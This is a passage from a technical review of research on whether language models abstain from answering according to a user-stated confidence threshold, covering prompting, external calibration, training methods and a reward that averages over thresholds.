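GPT-4o responded to the instruction, but when T was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. Below about 54% confidence, it usually abstained at any threshold. It also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining. The multiplier, which should be 1, was 0.66 for Gemma and 1.05 for DeepSeek.

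Another experiment supports the claim that confidence helps cause abstention. The researchers averaged Gemma's internal activity separately over questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model handled new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Because the researchers chose the questions for the averages partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, the push may also have acted directly on the tendency to abstain. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence.

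Kalai and colleagues also found that four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough. The prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) give point scores for multiple-choice questions, ranging from 1 for a right answer and -8 for an error to 8 for a right answer and -1 for an error. According to Moon's summary, the models refused more when penalties were higher but did not make the decisions that would maximize their score. They did better when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

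### Why the results differ

Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the larger model responded more when given a probability in three of the model families that Moon compared. Size can't explain all of it, because GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to penalties, although both are far more capable than the open models in Moon's experiments.

The task probably matters more. Kumaran and colleagues offered four answers and a numbered option for abstaining, so the model could compare all five at once. With a short-answer question, the model has to produce an answer and judge it, often in the same reply. Kumaran's prompt also described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which a model may choose more readily than admitting ignorance. The prompt stated the required confidence directly, whereas the model has to convert a penalty of 10 points into a threshold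 of 91%. Conversion can't be the whole problem, however, because Moon's prompts also stated the threshold directly.

Moon's main comparison also used different thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, while Kumaran and colleagues included very low ones, which makes a weak response to the threshold easier to detect.

Their results also depended on the prompt. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. That was reasonable for studying how Gemma abstains, but an operator who writes one ordinary prompt shouldn't expect the same behavior.

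### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then showed it the answer in a new conversation and asked whether it was correct. Moon took the probability the model gave to "True" as its raw confidence, and used questions with known answers to convert this number into a probability of being right. The program released the answer only if that probability was above t. Coverage can't rise as t increases, because the program compares the same probability with a higher threshold.

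With the external threshold, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5 (71% of those answers were right), 17% at t = 0.75 (82% right) and 4% at t = 0.9 (89% right). With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The external threshold scored clearly higher at t = 0.5. At t = 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at t = 0.9 neither method scored much higher than declining every question, because few of the models' answers were that reliable.

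These figures depend on having labelled questions like the ones users will ask. When Moon calibrated the confidence on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program released 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by declining every question. The same raw confidence evidently meant fewer right answers on PopQA. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which did less harm. The external threshold thus lets an operator control how often a model answers, but does not guarantee how often it will be right.

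### Training a model to follow the number

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to apply the threshold itself. For each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions, the training target was the model's answer if its recalibrated confidence was above the stated threshold and "I don't know" if it wasn't. The prompts stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At 0.75, it answered 1%.

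Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that figure from 1% to more than 90%. The model had apparently learned to decline in response to a particular form of prompt, and an ordinary request for brevity undid this.

Training with four thresholds instead of two helped. The model then answered 64% of questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never answered a question it had declined at a lower threshold. But it still scored no better than always abstaining at 0.75, and the request for brevity again made it answer 93% of the questions. This was a single training run with more examples than before, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone. A Qwen model trained with two thresholds did score better than always abstaining at 0.75, also in a single run.

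Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to follow a stated threshold. Wu and colleagues first gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters a random confidence threshold t with each mathematics problem, and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 - t). The model became more cautious overall, even at t = 0, where it should always answer, and its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

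In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) avoided the problem by training a separate model for each penalty. Each model did best at the penalty it was trained for, but an operator would need a new model for every level of risk. Arora and colleagues used GracefulRL to teach one model five levels of caution, each with its own fixed instruction, rather than a threshold that can take any value.

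### A reward that covers every threshold

Wu and colleagues aim for what they call behavioral calibration, where a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t that the user sets. Their second method, verbalized confidence, removes the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and a program withholds the answer if q is below t. The reward is the average this policy would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

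For a given t, a right answer earns 1, an error earns -1 and an abstention earns 2t - 1. If the model states q, the program would release the answer at every threshold below q and withhold it at every threshold above q. The withheld part contributes the integral of 2t - 1 from q to 1, which is q - q². A released right answer contributes q, and a released error contributes -q. The total reward is therefore

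2q - q² for a right answer, and -q² for a wrong one.

This is the same as the RLCR reward, so the average is highest when q equals the true probability of being right. Accurate confidence is therefore enough for adjustable abstention, because a model that maximizes the average reward also makes the best decision at every threshold, even if training never included a threshold.

The table compares the trained model with others on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, which was not part of the training. The larger models were only prompted to state their confidence.

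| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3 4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| | Qwen3 4B, verbalized confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3 4B, before training | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| | Qwen3 4B, verbalized confidence | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

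On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, without losing accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill models can learn separately from knowledge and apply to new subjects. The SimpleQA results support this only in part, because the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones but its stated confidence was still far too high. The published scores imply that with a threshold of 50%, it would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly, down from at least 80% before training. An operator who set that threshold would expect most of the released answers to be right.

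### An experiment that would decide

A useful test would give the strongest current models and some small ones the same questions, in both short-answer and multiple-choice form. Researchers would state thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95, sometimes directly and sometimes as penalties, and would fix the wording before seeing any results. Each model would also have to answer every question once without the option to abstain, to show which questions it would have got right.

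Researchers could then look at the answers a model drops as the threshold rises. If it gives an answer at t = 0.5 but withholds it at 0.75, its estimated chance of being right should lie between those values, and between 50% and 75% of such answers should be right. A model that only becomes more cautious at higher thresholds could fail this test even if the share of questions it answers falls steadily. The researchers should also add harmless instructions, such as a request for brevity, and compare the model's decisions with those produced by an external threshold calibrated on other subjects.

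If large models declined at the stated confidence level when given it in ordinary wording, Kalai and colleagues' stated rules would be enough to adjust abstention to the stakes. If the models failed to do this but an external threshold worked, developers would do better to train models to report their confidence and let a separate program decide whether to answer. If both methods failed on new subjects, the confidence estimates would be at fault, and no way of stating the threshold would fix them.
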